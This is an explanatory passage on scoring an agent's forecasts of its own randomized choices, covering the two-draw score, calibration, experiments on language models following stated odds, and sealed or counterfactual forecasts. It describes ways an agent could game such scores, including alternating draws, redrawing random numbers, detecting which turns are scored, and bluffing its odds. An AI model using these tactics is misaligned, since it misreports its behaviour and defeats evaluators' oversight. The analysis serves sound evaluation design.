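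The second term removes a bias caused by the limited number of draws. Without it, the penalty would be (m - p)², the squared gap between the observed frequency and the report, which averages (p - q)² + q(1 - q)/n. With ten draws, an agent that accurately reported 50% would receive an average penalty of 0.025, while one that accurately reported 0% would receive none. The penalty would therefore favor predictable actions, as the Brier score does, but a tenth as strongly. In simulations with samples of 2 to 46, Boeken and colleagues confirmed that the uncorrected estimate is biased in small samples and that theirs is not.

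The theorem doesn't require the accurate forecast to be unique. In the bank run, reports of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all have a divergence of zero, so the newspaper would have no reason to prefer one. But the scorer would need at least two independent runs on the same bank by the same depositors, which nobody can arrange. At the fork, the scorer can ask the agent to draw again.

### What happens when the agent alternates

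The two-draw score fails if the agent can make its second draw depend on its first. Suppose it has stated a 30% chance of going Left. Whichever way it goes first, it then scores best by switching. After a Left, a second Left scores -0.49 and a Right scores +0.21. After a Right, a Left scores +0.21 and a second Right scores -0.09.

An agent that always alternates between Left and Right scores p(1 - p) on every pair, while an honest agent averages zero. The alternating agent scores 0.21 if it says 30%, even though it goes Left half the time, and 0.25 if it says 50%. An agent might alternate without meaning to cheat, for example if it looks at its past turns and tries to keep them balanced.

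To see how dependence changes the score in general, let B be the probability that both draws are Left. If each draw on its own has odds q, the expected score is

-(p - q)² - (B - q²).

If the draws are independent, B equals q² and the second term is zero. For an alternating agent that is equally likely to start with either turn, q is 0.5 and B is 0, so the second term adds 0.25.

Dependence between the draws can also lower an honest agent's score. Suppose the agent goes Left if it rains and Right if it stays dry, the probability of rain is 0.3, and both draws take place on the same day. Then B is 0.3, and the accurate report of 30% scores -0.21 on average, the same as under the Brier score. An agent whose two draws always match would therefore again gain by being predictable.

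The odds must also be the same on both draws. If the agent says 30% but goes Left with probability 0.1 on the first draw and 0.5 on the second, it earns 0.04 on average, even if the draws are independent. In the extreme case, it always goes Left first and Right second, which it can do without memory if it knows which draw is which.

A scorer who is testing software can keep it from remembering earlier draws by starting each draw afresh. Foster gave each decision its own conversation, except when testing the effect of showing models their history. But two copies of an agent can still coordinate if they share a signal, so each copy needs its own random number. Suppose both receive the same random number u, and one goes Left if u is below 0.3 and the other if u is above 0.7. Each goes Left with the stated probability, but they never both go Left, and they earn 0.09 on average.

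Hiding which draws will count also helps. Suppose the agent must make 100 draws before the scorer picks two at random. An agent that states 50% and alternates outcomes then gains only about 0.0025 on average, instead of 0.25. One that states 30% and alternates now loses about 0.04 on average. The agent also can't follow its stated odds only on the draws that count, because it doesn't know which those are.

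Choosing pairs at random makes the score depend almost entirely on frequency, so the agent that says 50% and alternates scores nearly as well as one that flips a fair coin. A shuttle company might be satisfied with either, but an opponent trying to guess the agent's next turn would find the alternating one much easier to predict.

Some choices come up only once. When Casalaina-Martin and colleagues lack repeated observations, they pair cases with similar characteristics and treat each pair as two draws from the same distribution. A scorer could pair similar mornings at the fork, but this is risky if the agent's odds differ between them. If the agent says 30% on both mornings but draws at 20% on one and 40% on the other, it gains 0.01 on average, because its errors have opposite signs.

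Most work on scoring with several observations can take these conditions for granted. Ramdas (2026), in *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, designs contracts that pay developers according to the evidence that their technology works. In one class of problems, a contract needs two independent observations to get an honest estimate of the average effect and meet the paper's statistical requirements. Ramdas assumes that the developer's report doesn't change the data and that the experiment is verifiable, and calls strategic manipulation of the data "arguably impossible to handle". An agent forecasting its own action produces the data, so the scorer cannot ignore the possibility of manipulation.

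### How many draws it takes to detect a mismatch

Two draws can give the agent the right incentive, but the scorer can't tell from them whether the agent was honest. In the 30% example, the average payments for honest drawing and a fair coin differ by 0.04, while the payment for an honest pair has a standard deviation of 0.21. To check an agent's odds, the scorer needs a much longer record.

The usual method tests whether the observed frequency is too far from the stated probability to be due to chance. The scorer chooses a *significance level*, which is the risk of accusing an honest agent, and a *power*, which is the probability of detecting a mismatch of a given size. The next table uses the formula in *Sample sizes required*, from the NIST handbook, with a significance level of 5% and a power of 80%. The agent has said "30% Left" in every row.

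| Actual probability of Left | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 44 |
| 0.40 | 172 |
| 0.35 | 676 |
| 0.31 | about 16,600 |

A common shortcut, which uses the variance at 30% throughout, gives about 660 draws for the third row. Halving the mismatch roughly quadruples the number of draws needed to detect it, so small mismatches soon require more draws than most agents will ever make.

The test also assumes independent draws. An agent that says 50% and alternates between two actions will never fail it, because its frequency is always as close to one half as possible. The scorer can catch this agent by counting how often consecutive draws differ. Ten flips of a fair coin alternate perfectly with probability 1 in 512.

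### Inspecting the drawing procedure

If the agent uses an outside randomizer, the scorer may be able to see the random number as well as the turn, which can expose a mismatch much sooner. Suppose an agent says it has a 30% chance of going Left, draws 0.62 and goes Left. The turn alone is consistent with its report, but the scorer can tell from the number that the agent broke its own rule.

If the agent that obeys only half of its Left draws says 30% and sets its cutoff at 0.3, it goes Left 15% of the time. By the same formula, a scorer who saw only its turns would need 64 of them to detect the mismatch with 80% power. A scorer who also saw the random numbers would detect it the first time the agent drew a number below 0.3 and went Right, which would take about seven trips on average.

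The scorer has to know the cutoff before the draw, and which random number the agent was supposed to use. Foster's randomizer let a model request up to four numbers for each decision and choose how to use them. If the cutoff were 0.3, an agent that wanted to go Left could keep drawing until it got a number below that. With four attempts, it would succeed 76% of the time, and its last draw would appear to justify going Left. To catch this, the scorer needs a record of every draw, or a rule that only the first one counts.

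Even when an agent has no separate randomizer to inspect, the scorer may be able to see its odds. A language model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) by sampling from a probability distribution. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the models in Foster's experiment answer with a single token, so anyone who can run such a model on their own computer can read the probability of "Left" without taking any draws. With reasoning switched on, the answer depends on the text the model produced first, so the last distribution gives the odds for only one line of reasoning. The scorer then has to run the model many times to estimate its overall odds. With the commercial models, Foster could see only summaries of the reasoning, and the providers did not disclose all the sampling settings.

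Inspecting the agent's cutoff shows what it was trying to do, and its success can be checked by counting its turns over repeated draws. If the cutoff is 0.3 but a faulty randomizer produces too many low numbers, the agent may pass inspection even though it goes Left 40% of the time.

### Calibration without foresight

Forecasters usually summarize a long record by asking whether it is *calibrated*, meaning that events given any particular probability happened about that often. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a system that assigns 1,000 patients a 10% probability of cancer, which is calibrated if about 100 of them have it. The paper also points out that calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If half the pictures in a collection show dogs and half show cats, a program that gives every picture a 50% probability of showing a dog is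 perfectly calibrated but can't tell the animals apart.

The Brier score measures both qualities. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits Murphy (1973) with splitting it into three parts. Written as a penalty, so that lower is better, the average Brier score is

reliability - resolution + uncertainty.

To calculate these, we group the forecasts by their stated probability. *Reliability* is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often the event happened in that group, so zero is best, despite the name. *Resolution* is the variance of the groups' frequencies, and is high if the forecaster separates likely cases from unlikely ones. *Uncertainty* is v(1 - v), where v is the overall frequency of the event. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every strictly proper score splits into parts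 of this kind.

When someone forecasts the weather or a football match, only the first two parts depend on the forecaster. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) describes the uncertainty term as the part of the outcome's variance that is "out of control". An agent that draws its own action controls all three parts. The table shows long-run results for five agents that face the fork many times.

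| What the agent says and does | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% and draws at 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always says 10% and draws at 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Says 10% half the time and 90% half the time, and draws at those odds | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Says 0% half the time and 100% half the time, and does as it says | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
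| Says 0% half the time and 100% half the time, and does the opposite | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

The first four agents have perfect reliability because they draw at their stated odds. A weather forecaster would need to know something about which days would be wet to reach a resolution of 0.16. The third agent reaches it by choosing different odds on different trips, which it could do by flipping a coin. The last agent's resolution is as high as the fourth's because resolution doesn't depend on direction, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes about a completely inverted forecast.

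To be perfectly reliable, an agent that states many different odds must still be able to produce each of them and must not change its mind afterwards. A good record is therefore evidence that the agent can control its odds and sticks to the ones it reports. The agent that ignored half of its Left draws would have had a poor record. But a good record isn't evidence of foresight, since the matcher would be as reliable as the planner.

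Measuring reliability can also hide errors if the agent states many different probabilities, because the scorer has to group nearby ones. For example, an agent might choose Left 50% of the time when it says 32%, and 20% of the time when it says 38%. If it says each equally often and the scorer puts both in one group, the average report and the frequency of Left will both be 35%, and the agent will look perfectly calibrated. Kumar and colleagues prove that grouping never makes the calibration error look larger and can hide almost all of it. For one image classifier, the measured error was about 0.02 with the usual 15 groups, but the true error was at least twice that. The two-draw score avoids this problem because it compares both draws with the same report.

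If the photographer declares a 90% probability of working by day because she will work at night only if it rains, and she really lets the weather decide, then a good record over many days is also evidence that she knows how often it rains. But she could match the same declarations without knowing anything about the weather by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 each morning and working by day if it is below 0.9.

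## Whether people and language models can carry out the odds they state

So far we have assumed that the agent at the fork can go Left with whatever probability it names. Without a randomizer, it has to produce the odds itself, and only experiments can show whether it does. Language models are convenient subjects because they can answer the same question hundreds of times with no memory of their earlier answers.

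### Nine prescribed probabilities

In a preprint, Foster gave six models a task with no opponent and no prize. The prompt offered two letters, such as J and F, and told the model to choose one with a given probability and otherwise choose the other. The nine probabilities were one half, four smaller ones (1%, 10%, 25% and one third) and the four that complete those to 100% (99%, 90%, 75% and two thirds). Because models often favor a particular letter or whichever option comes first, Foster used 12 versions of the prompt for each probability, varying the letters and their order. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each made 480 choices per probability, and the three commercial models each made 120.

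The task tests only whether a model can act with a probability of one third when it has no reason to do anything else. It doesn't test whether the model meant the number, because the experimenter picked it.

When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they nearly always took the more likely action. At the eight unequal probabilities, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 did so in all 3,840 of their choices, and Haiku and Gemini in all 960 of theirs. Luna took the less likely letter 6 times in 960, while following the prescribed probabilities would have given about 166. The table shows how often each model chose a letter it was supposed to choose a third of the time, along with the mean error, which is the average gap between the prescribed probability and the observed share over all nine probabilities.

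| Model | Share at a prescribed 33.3%, alone | Same, with randomizer | Mean error alone (points) | Mean error with randomizer | Mean error of exact drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 40.0% | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.3% | 36.7% | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 37.5% | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 31.0% | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0% | 37.3% | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
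| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 3.8% | 31.9% | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

An agent that always took the more likely action, and split its choices evenly when the stated probability was 1/2, would have a mean error of 15.4 points. This habit therefore accounts for most of the error when no randomizer is used. With a randomizer, the errors are about the size that chance alone would produce.

Turning off reasoning helped only Qwen3.8, whose mean error fell to 9.1 points. Gemma 4 still chose the more likely letter every time. Nemotron got worse because it favored whichever letter came first in the instruction's statement of the odds. It chose that letter 56% of the time even when instructed to choose it 1% of the time.

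Yang and Zhang (2025) had found the same pattern a year earlier. In *Failure to Mix*, they asked eight models to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, repeating the question 100 times at each of many values of p. All eight models almost always answered "0" when p was below one half and "1" when it was above. When asked to answer "1" 49% of the time, they answered "0" nearly every time. Setting Gemini 2.5 Pro to its highest *temperature*, which gives less likely words a better chance, made essentially no difference.

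At the fork, an agent like this would have the response function f(p) = 0 for reports below one half and f(p) = 1 for reports above it. Only reports of 0 and 1 would then be accurate, except possibly a report of exactly one half. The argument that truthfulness gives no reason to prefer one report over another fails for such an agent, because it never goes Left after reporting "30% Left", so the true report is "0% Left".

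### Describing odds without producing them

Models can understand an instruction to randomize and still fail to carry it out. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. But when they asked it to describe the distribution in a single call, it gave 0.70 and 0.30.

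The *total variation distance* measures the gap between the observed shares and the targets on a scale from 0 to 1. For two options, it is the difference between one option's observed share and its target. Across five tasks, the average distance was 0.52 when the model gave one answer per call. Rewording the request, warning the model about its bias, showing it examples and asking for step-by-step reasoning never brought the average below 0.43. Asking for a description reduced it to 0.03.

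A model that compares a random number with a cutoff, as the agent at the fork does, can still miss its stated odds because it has to make up the number. Jang and colleagues asked for a random integer from 1 to 100 and got 42 in 78% of calls. Numbers between 0 and 1 clustered around 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.11. If their spread is roughly bell-shaped, only about 1% of them fall below a cutoff of 0.3, and about 99% fall below 0.8. An agent that used such numbers would follow the rule correctly, but its chance of acting would be almost a step function of the probability it stated.

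Something similar seems to happen when models reason. In Foster's task, a keyword search of Gemma 4's reasoning found an imagined outcome, such as the result of a die roll, in about 64% of replies. Yet when the letters had unequal probabilities, the model never chose the less likely one.

Part of the cause is the training that turns a *base model*, which predicts text, into an assistant that follows instructions. In all three model families that Jang and colleagues compared, the assistant was further from the target than its base model, with average distances of 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54, compared with about 0.20 for the base models. In a fourth family, OLMo-2, the distance grew with each stage of this training, from 0.24 to 0.44. Extra training on material other than instructions did not have this effect. The base models were also unreliable, so the later training made an existing weakness worse.

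In these tests someone else chose the odds, but in one of Yang and Zhang's experiments the models calculated them. The models had to assign a fragment of genetic sequence to one of two genes that it matched equally well. Earlier fragments had gone 1,000 times to gene A and 1,500 times to gene B, and the final counts were supposed to mirror the true ratio. All five models calculated that they should answer A 40% of the time, but they almost never did. 40% was the correct rate for the task, but as a forecast of the models' own answers it was too high by nearly 40 percentage points.

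### When the agent can see its earlier choices

A person who has gone Right four times in a row may feel that a Left is due. Foster had the models make ten choices in a row at the same prescribed probability, with their earlier choices listed, to see whether a similar tendency to balance their choices would help them.

At 1/2, the list brought five of the six models to shares between 49% and 55%. This was a large improvement for Luna, which had chosen the named letter 94% of the time in the same sequences without the list. But the five models reached those shares by switching letters between consecutive choices 80% to 99% of the time, whereas a fair coin would switch half the time. Such alternation defeats the two-draw score. Nemotron, the sixth model, switched only 41% of the time, and its share stayed at 65%.

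Two models also produced sequences that closely matched the stated odds more often than chance would. At 1/2, all 48 of Gemma 4's sequences and 46 of Qwen3.8's 48 contained exactly five of each letter. A fair coin would produce about 12 such sequences in 48. At 1/3, Gemma 4 chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, which would again happen about 12 times by chance. The other four models almost always chose the more likely letter when the probabilities were unequal, with or without a list.

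When Yang and Zhang asked for several answers in one reply, the second answer tended to compensate for the first. When asked for ten answers with a 15% chance of "1" each, most models usually gave exactly one "1", which independent draws would do only about 35% of the time.

This kind of balancing may explain a more favorable result in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025), where some models' samples matched the target distribution more closely than a true random sampler's did. Such a close match is useful in a representative list, but it is evidence against random drawing, because independent draws scatter around their target.

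A shuttle company that only needs the total for two weeks might not mind a quota. But if it had to decide each evening which bus to send the next morning, "50% Left" would be poor advice, because the company could predict the next trip almost certainly from the previous one.

### Fifty percent of what?

In the task with separate conversations, Gemini's nearly perfect result at 1/2 is an average of two rates that aren't close to one half. It chose the named letter 35% of the time when the prompt listed it first and 67% of the time when the prompt listed it second, for an overall rate of 51%.

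Gemma 4 provides a purer case in a game that Foster also used. Two players each pick one of two actions, and one player, the matcher, wants the picks to agree. When the payoffs favored neither action, Gemma 4 as matcher picked the action listed first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. Each action came first in half the prompts, so Gemma 4 picked each one 50% of the time overall, even though every reply was predictable from its prompt.

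Suppose this model reports a 50% chance of picking the action called Top. The report is accurate over all the prompts together. But over repetitions of any single prompt, the actual probability is 0 or 1, so the report is off by 50 percentage points, the largest error a report of 50% can have. The model behaves the same way in both cases, and only what we count as a repetition of its choice differs. One event belongs to many classes of similar events, and its frequency can differ from class to class. Philosophers of probability call this the *reference-class problem*.

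The two-draw score can't be computed until the scorer decides what counts as a repetition. If the scorer shows the model the same prompt twice, both draws come out the same and a report of 50% gets -0.25. If the scorer shuffles the order of the actions separately for each draw, the draws are independent and the report gets 0 on average. Both scores are correct, but they apply to different sets of repetitions. A report of "the probability of Left" therefore can't be true or false unless the set of repetitions is stated.

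The photographer's stated 90% chance of working by day was also accurate only as an average over all kinds of weather, since she would certainly work at night if it rained. Listing order affects Gemma 4's choices much as the weather affected hers, but she had a reason to respond to rain and could have told her client about it. Some of the features that change a model's odds are hard to anticipate. In a version of the game that gave Gemma 4 the other role and had it answer without reasoning, it chose one action in 21% of replies when the basic prize was $10, 40% when it was $100 and 25% when it was $1,000, although multiplying every prize by ten doesn't change the best strategy.

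A randomizer removes most of the difficulty, because the order of the actions in the prompt doesn't affect the chance that a fresh random number falls below 0.5. When Gemma 4 played the matcher in the neutral game without a randomizer, two replies to the same prompt always agreed. With a randomizer, they agreed half the time, as two flips of a fair coin would.

### Randomness from outside

A model with a randomizer still has to use it properly. In the task with prescribed probabilities, all six models requested a random number in more than 99% of their choices. They nearly always chose the named letter if the number fell below the prescribed probability, p. In almost all the exceptions, the choices fit the rule of choosing the named letter if the number is at least 1 - p, which gives that letter the same probability.

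At a probability of 1/2, every possible choice fits one of the two rules, so a model could look at the number first and then adopt whichever rule gives a particular letter. Gemma 4 followed the mirror-image rule in 201 of its 480 choices at 1/2, but it chose the named letter 48.5% of the time, which is close to 1/2 and gives no sign that it selected rules to favor a letter. Still, a scorer inspecting the drawing procedure has to know in advance both where the cutoff is and which side of it means Left.

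Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, tried to give the model less outside help. They adapted *rejection sampling*, a standard way of turning draws from one distribution into draws from another, so that a model could carry it out in words. To go Left 30% of the time, the agent receives a proposal from outside, Left or Right with equal probability. It always accepts a Right, and it accepts a Left with probability 3/7. If it rejects the proposal, it gets another. Out of 14 proposals, it accepts an average of 7 Rights and 3 Lefts, so 30% of the accepted proposals are Left.

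The method improved all four models tested and in most cases cut the error by more than half. For Llama 3.1, the average error over 101 probabilities fell from about 20 points to about 6. With 100 samples at each probability, even exact drawing would show an average error of about 3 points, so some real error remained.

Much of the gain comes from the randomness of the outside proposals. Accepting a Left with probability 3/7 is itself a random choice of the kind that models make badly, but the proposals would help even an agent that cannot randomize at all. Such an agent could accept a proposal whenever the correct chance of accepting it is at least one half. It would then never go Left for targets below 1/3, go Left half the time for targets between 1/3 and 2/3, and always go Left for higher targets. Its average error would be about 14 points, compared with 25 for an agent that always takes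 the likelier action. One Llama reply printed by Xiao and colleagues follows the same rule. It calculates a chance of 1/3, notes that no random numbers are available, and rejects the proposal because 1/3 is less than one half.

They also tested how much the wording contributes by always proposing the same outcome, which removed the outside randomness. Llama's error then fell to only about 12 points. Describing the task as rejection sampling seems to help by itself. The reason is unclear, because the model often got the formula wrong and correcting it did not improve the full method's results.

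A model may also leave its randomizer unused. In other versions of the matching game, Foster raised the matcher's prize for agreeing on Top to four or eight times the basic prize. In theory, the matcher should still choose Top half the time, because the opponent could exploit any other odds. Gemma 4 requested random numbers in 98% of its decisions in the neutral version but in only 7% with the raised prizes, and at the highest prize it chose Top 99% of the time. Haiku kept requesting random numbers in nearly every decision and came close to the theoretical odds. Both models could carry out a mixture when the instructions prescribed one, so Gemma 4 was able to randomize in the game but mostly didn't.

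### How well people randomize

Experiments with people mostly use games, in which an opponent gives each player a reason to be unpredictable. Under *minimax* theory, each player should use odds that an opponent could not profit from knowing. O'Neill (1987), in *Nonmetric test of the minimax theory of two-person zerosum games*, found that the players' average frequencies almost exactly matched the theory's predictions, but individual players departed from them. Averaging over players hid these departures, much as averaging over prompts hid Gemma 4's fixed choices.

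Brown and Rosenthal (1990) reanalyzed O'Neill's data in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis* and found strong evidence that players' choices depended on earlier ones, so their order was not random either. Several players responded to their opponents' past moves, and no player came closer to the theory with experience.

Professional athletes do better. Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, studied the direction of first serves in ten important tennis matches. The theory predicts that a server will win equally often in both directions, because he would otherwise favor the more successful one until the receiver adjusted. They divided the serves into 40 sets by match, server and side of the court, and could reject equal success in only one. (Pete Sampras, serving from one side in a 1995 final, won 61% of points after serving left and 85% after serving right.) But even these players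 switched direction too often for their serves to be independent draws. *Nash at Wimbledon*, a later analysis of about half a million serves, also found that professionals fit the theory far better than O'Neill's subjects did.

Soccer players taking penalties may not have this flaw. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, found that their choices were independent of one another and equally successful. The reason may be that a tennis player serves again within a minute, while a penalty taker may wait weeks between kicks and so has fewer recent choices to balance.

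None of these players named their odds beforehand, so the results show that people can vary their choices in roughly useful proportions, but not that someone who says "30%" can hit 30% rather than 40%. Studies of *probability matching*, the tendency to choose each option about as often as it turns out to be right, are somewhat more relevant. If a light comes on at the left 70% of the time, many people guess left on about 70% of trials and are right 58% of the time, although always guessing left would make them right 70% of the time. Foster points out that Gemma 4 has the opposite habit of always taking the likelier action. Probability matching lowers people's accuracy in a guessing task, but it would help them carry out stated odds because their choices already follow a probability without any device.

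People share some of the models' weaknesses. Xiao and colleagues cite an experiment in which the results people imagined for a coin flip depended on whether the question mentioned only heads or only tails. In the matching game with the eightfold prize, 96% of the human subjects in an earlier study chose Top, as did nearly all the models.

People, like the models, can get their randomness from an outside source, and some will pay for it. Foster describes a 2017 experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva in which 29% of subjects paid a small fee at least once to have a simulated coin choose between two lotteries for them. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer would never pay for a coin flip, so these subjects seem to have valued either the randomness itself or having the choice made for them.

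### Telling inability from bluffing

Suppose an agent says "30% Left" and then goes Right ten times out of ten. This record was enough to expose the bluffer, who had decided on Right before speaking. But a language model without a randomizer could produce the same record without deciding beforehand, and more trips would not help the scorer tell the two apart, so the scorer can conclude that the report was false but not that it was insincere.

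If a model says it will go Left 30% of the time but doesn't, offering it a randomizer helps to show why. If it then goes Left about 30% of the time, it had lacked the means to do what it said. If it ignores the randomizer or overrides the draw, the failure has another cause, such as a preference for Right. The test isn't conclusive, because a model that was bluffing could start following the draw if it realized it was being tested.

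Without a randomizer, a model that always takes the likelier action can still report truthfully by saying 0% or 100%. This requires it to know how it behaves, and whether models can predict their own behavior is a separate question. Some of the relevant knowledge is easy to get. In Foster's task, 88% of Nemotron's reasoning replies mentioned that it could not produce a random outcome. If an agent knows this about itself and knows which action it will therefore take, "30% Left" is untruthful even if the agent would have liked to go left 30% of the time.

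An agent that can see its past turns has more control over its total than over any single turn. It can make "five Lefts in ten trips" true almost at will. But if it also gives 50% as the odds that its next turn will be Left, that report will be false for anyone who knows its last turn, which shows that the agent has been balancing its record instead of drawing at random.

With a randomizer, the models came close enough to every prescribed probability that it is fair to describe them as having full control over their odds. If their actions then differ from the stated probabilities by more than chance would explain, either the device was faulty or the agent did not request a draw or did not follow it. The same is true of a person with a pair of dice.

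A person without dice is the hardest to judge. Someone who says 30% and goes Left on 38 trips out of 100 may have tried honestly and drifted. Someone who switches direction too often may also be trying honestly, since even Wimbledon finalists do this. But people do vary their choices when they try to, so ten Rights in a row after "30% Left" is much stronger evidence of bluffing from a person than from a language model with no source of randomness.

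## Separating the forecast from the choice to measure self-knowledge

Repeated draws can't distinguish the planner at the fork, which chose its 30% before anyone asked, from the matcher, which picked the number when asked. To measure an agent's self-knowledge, a scorer has to stop the report from affecting the action. If the agent would go Left with the same probability whatever it reported, its response function is flat, as it is for rain, and only one report is true.

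The planner passes this test because yesterday's plan still makes it go Left 30% of the time. The matcher has to turn without knowing what it reported. If it then goes Left 60% of the time, its report of 30% was wrong, and the scorer can now find that out.

### Keeping the report away from the action

The simplest design is a *sealed forecast*. The agent writes down a probability, and the scorer hides it from the agent until after the turn. A person would remember the number, but a scorer testing software can start the turn from a state saved before the question. That state can include plans the agent had already made, but it must exclude anything the agent thought after the question. Otherwise, a matcher could choose 0.3, record it as its plan and then report it. A sealed forecast therefore tests whether the agent knows the plans and habits it already had.

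The scorer can also run two copies of the agent from the same state and ask one to forecast what the other will do. The acting copy never receives the question, so the scorer doesn't need to hide anything from it. The scorer can run the acting copy as many times as needed, which also provides the independent draws that the two-draw score requires.

In a *conditional* forecast, the agent states a probability for each of many situations, and the scorer then draws one at random and sees what the agent does in it. The photographer would say how likely she is to work by day if it is sunny, if it is cloudy and if it rains. Her overall figure of 90% depended partly on how often it rains, but these three depend only on her. A scorer can't erase a person's memory of her forecasts, but if she has made a hundred of them, it is hard for her to remember the right one and act on it.

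These designs hide the forecast from the acting agent, but a shuttle company would want to read it, and the company's response might change what the agent does. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, address a related risk that an *oracle*, an AI system that can only answer questions, might choose answers for their effect on readers. In their *counterfactual oracle*, the system hides the answer from everyone on a few random occasions, waits for the event, and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, people read the answer and the oracle earns nothing. The answer can influence people only when no reward depends on it, so the oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

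*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the scheme as two parallel worlds, and the reward comes only from the world where nobody reads the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides answers only in the world model the oracle uses for planning, never in the real world.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a forecast was public, the company earned 70% of what it would have earned had nobody seen the forecast, plus 60% of the forecast itself. The network learned to predict almost perfectly what each company would earn if nobody saw the forecast. But if that amount was 6 and the network publicly forecast 6, the company earned 7.8. The only accurate public forecast would have been 10.5. A shuttle company that read "30% Left" from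 such a forecaster would likewise learn how the agent would behave if the company hadn't read the forecast. That would help the company judge demand before changing the timetable, but the forecast may be wrong once the timetable has changed.

The scorer has to hide a self-forecast from the agent as well as from the company, because the agent still has to turn at the fork after answering, whereas the oracle shuts down. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. A scorer who discarded one self-forecast and asked the agent for another would create the same problem, because the first forecast would be about an agent that had just made a second.

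### Policies that any copy would foresee

Hiding the report removes its effect on the action, but the same agent still produces both and can coordinate them without communication, as two friends who lose each other in a city might both go to the main station. For example, an agent could adopt the policy of always going Left, and any copy of it would foresee this. Its sealed forecast of 100% would be correct and would show real knowledge of its policy. But the agent may have adopted the policy only to make itself easy to forecast. The Brier score still gives the best score to correct forecasts of certainty, so sealing the forecast does not remove the incentive to choose extreme odds.

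Whether an agent responds to this incentive depends partly on how it makes decisions. In an Alignment Forum post, Treutlein and Hudson consider a forecaster whose report is evidence about the outcome but doesn't cause it. One copy's report relates to another copy's turn in the same way. A forecaster that follows causal decision theory treats the odds as given while it chooses its report, and can settle only on an accurate one. One that follows evidential decision theory would treat its choice as evidence of what its copy will do, and would choose whichever report goes with the highest score.

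The scorer can remove the reward for certainty by combining a sealed forecast with the two-draw score, which gives the same average score to every accurate report. A weaker incentive would remain, because the agent still scores slightly lower if it is unsure what odds its copy will use. It could avoid this loss by always using 0.5, which is easy for a copy to guess.

Conditional forecasts don't rule out such policies, but they make them less attractive. An agent that always goes Left can forecast itself correctly in a hundred situations, but it must do so even in those where it would prefer to go Right. The photographer would work by day in all weathers for a large payment but not for a small one, so the scorer should keep payments small compared with what the agent cares about. The scorer should also be suspicious if the agent behaves the same way in every situation.

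If the scorer counts only withheld forecasts, the agent might be able to tell which turns count. If it normally sees its forecast before turning, it can infer from a missing forecast that the turn will be scored. It could then always forecast Left with certainty, go Left on the scored turns, and do as it likes on the others. Its forecasts would get perfect scores but be useless to the shuttle company. To prevent this, the scorer should never show the acting copy its forecast, and should hide any signs of the company's response, such as a missing bus. Even then, the agent's score gives it no reason to keep to a forecast the company has read, because those forecasts aren't scored.

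### Asking before the choice is made

A sealed forecast can also come too late, because an agent that has already decided may only have to report its decision. If the agent is a language model that reasons before acting, the scorer needs to know when in its reasoning the model chooses.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied this with the model gpt-oss-20b, which had to move through a small grid, pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose immediately between left, right, up and down. They found the point after which its preferred action stayed the same. Over 1,276 decisions, the median point was 49% of the way through the reasoning. Before that point, the preferred action had changed six times on average.

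The text gave little sign that the choice had settled. In 753 decisions, the model explicitly committed to an action in writing. In all but about 0.1% of these, its preference had already settled, typically more than 500 tokens earlier. Asking for a forecast just before the model announced its decision would therefore usually mean asking about a decision already made. Asking before the reasoning starts is a safer test of prediction, because the model would have to foresee its final preference after several changes.

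Okcu and colleagues also found that text in the model's reasoning strongly affects what it does. They added a sentence to the reasoning saying that the model's second-favorite action was correct. This always switched its preferred action to that one when the model had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and did so in 62.5% of cases even when the probability was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed the preferred action in only about 10% of cases overall. A forecast such as "I will probably go Left" is a weaker statement than "Left is correct", but it could well have a similar effect. The scorer should therefore ask for the forecast in a separate copy of the conversation and leave the original reasoning untouched.

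The study covers one model and one grid, in which some moves were better than others. It doesn't show when a model with a randomizer would settle on a cutoff. At the fork, a model might fix its cutoff early and draw its number at the end. The scorer would then have to ask for the forecast before the model fixed the cutoff, not just before the draw.

### Training a forecaster as if it had no influence

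A developer can train a forecaster as though its reports had no influence, instead of hiding the forecasts. A report p is *performatively stable* if it is the best report for the odds f(p) it produces. Treutlein and Hudson show that under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable reports are exactly the accurate ones. All three accurate reports in the bank run are therefore stable.

Training usually works by small steps along the *gradient*, the rate at which the expected score changes as the report rises. A positive gradient pushes the report up and a negative one pushes it down. If the report influences the odds, the full gradient is

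G″(p) × (f(p) - p) + G′(p) × f′(p).

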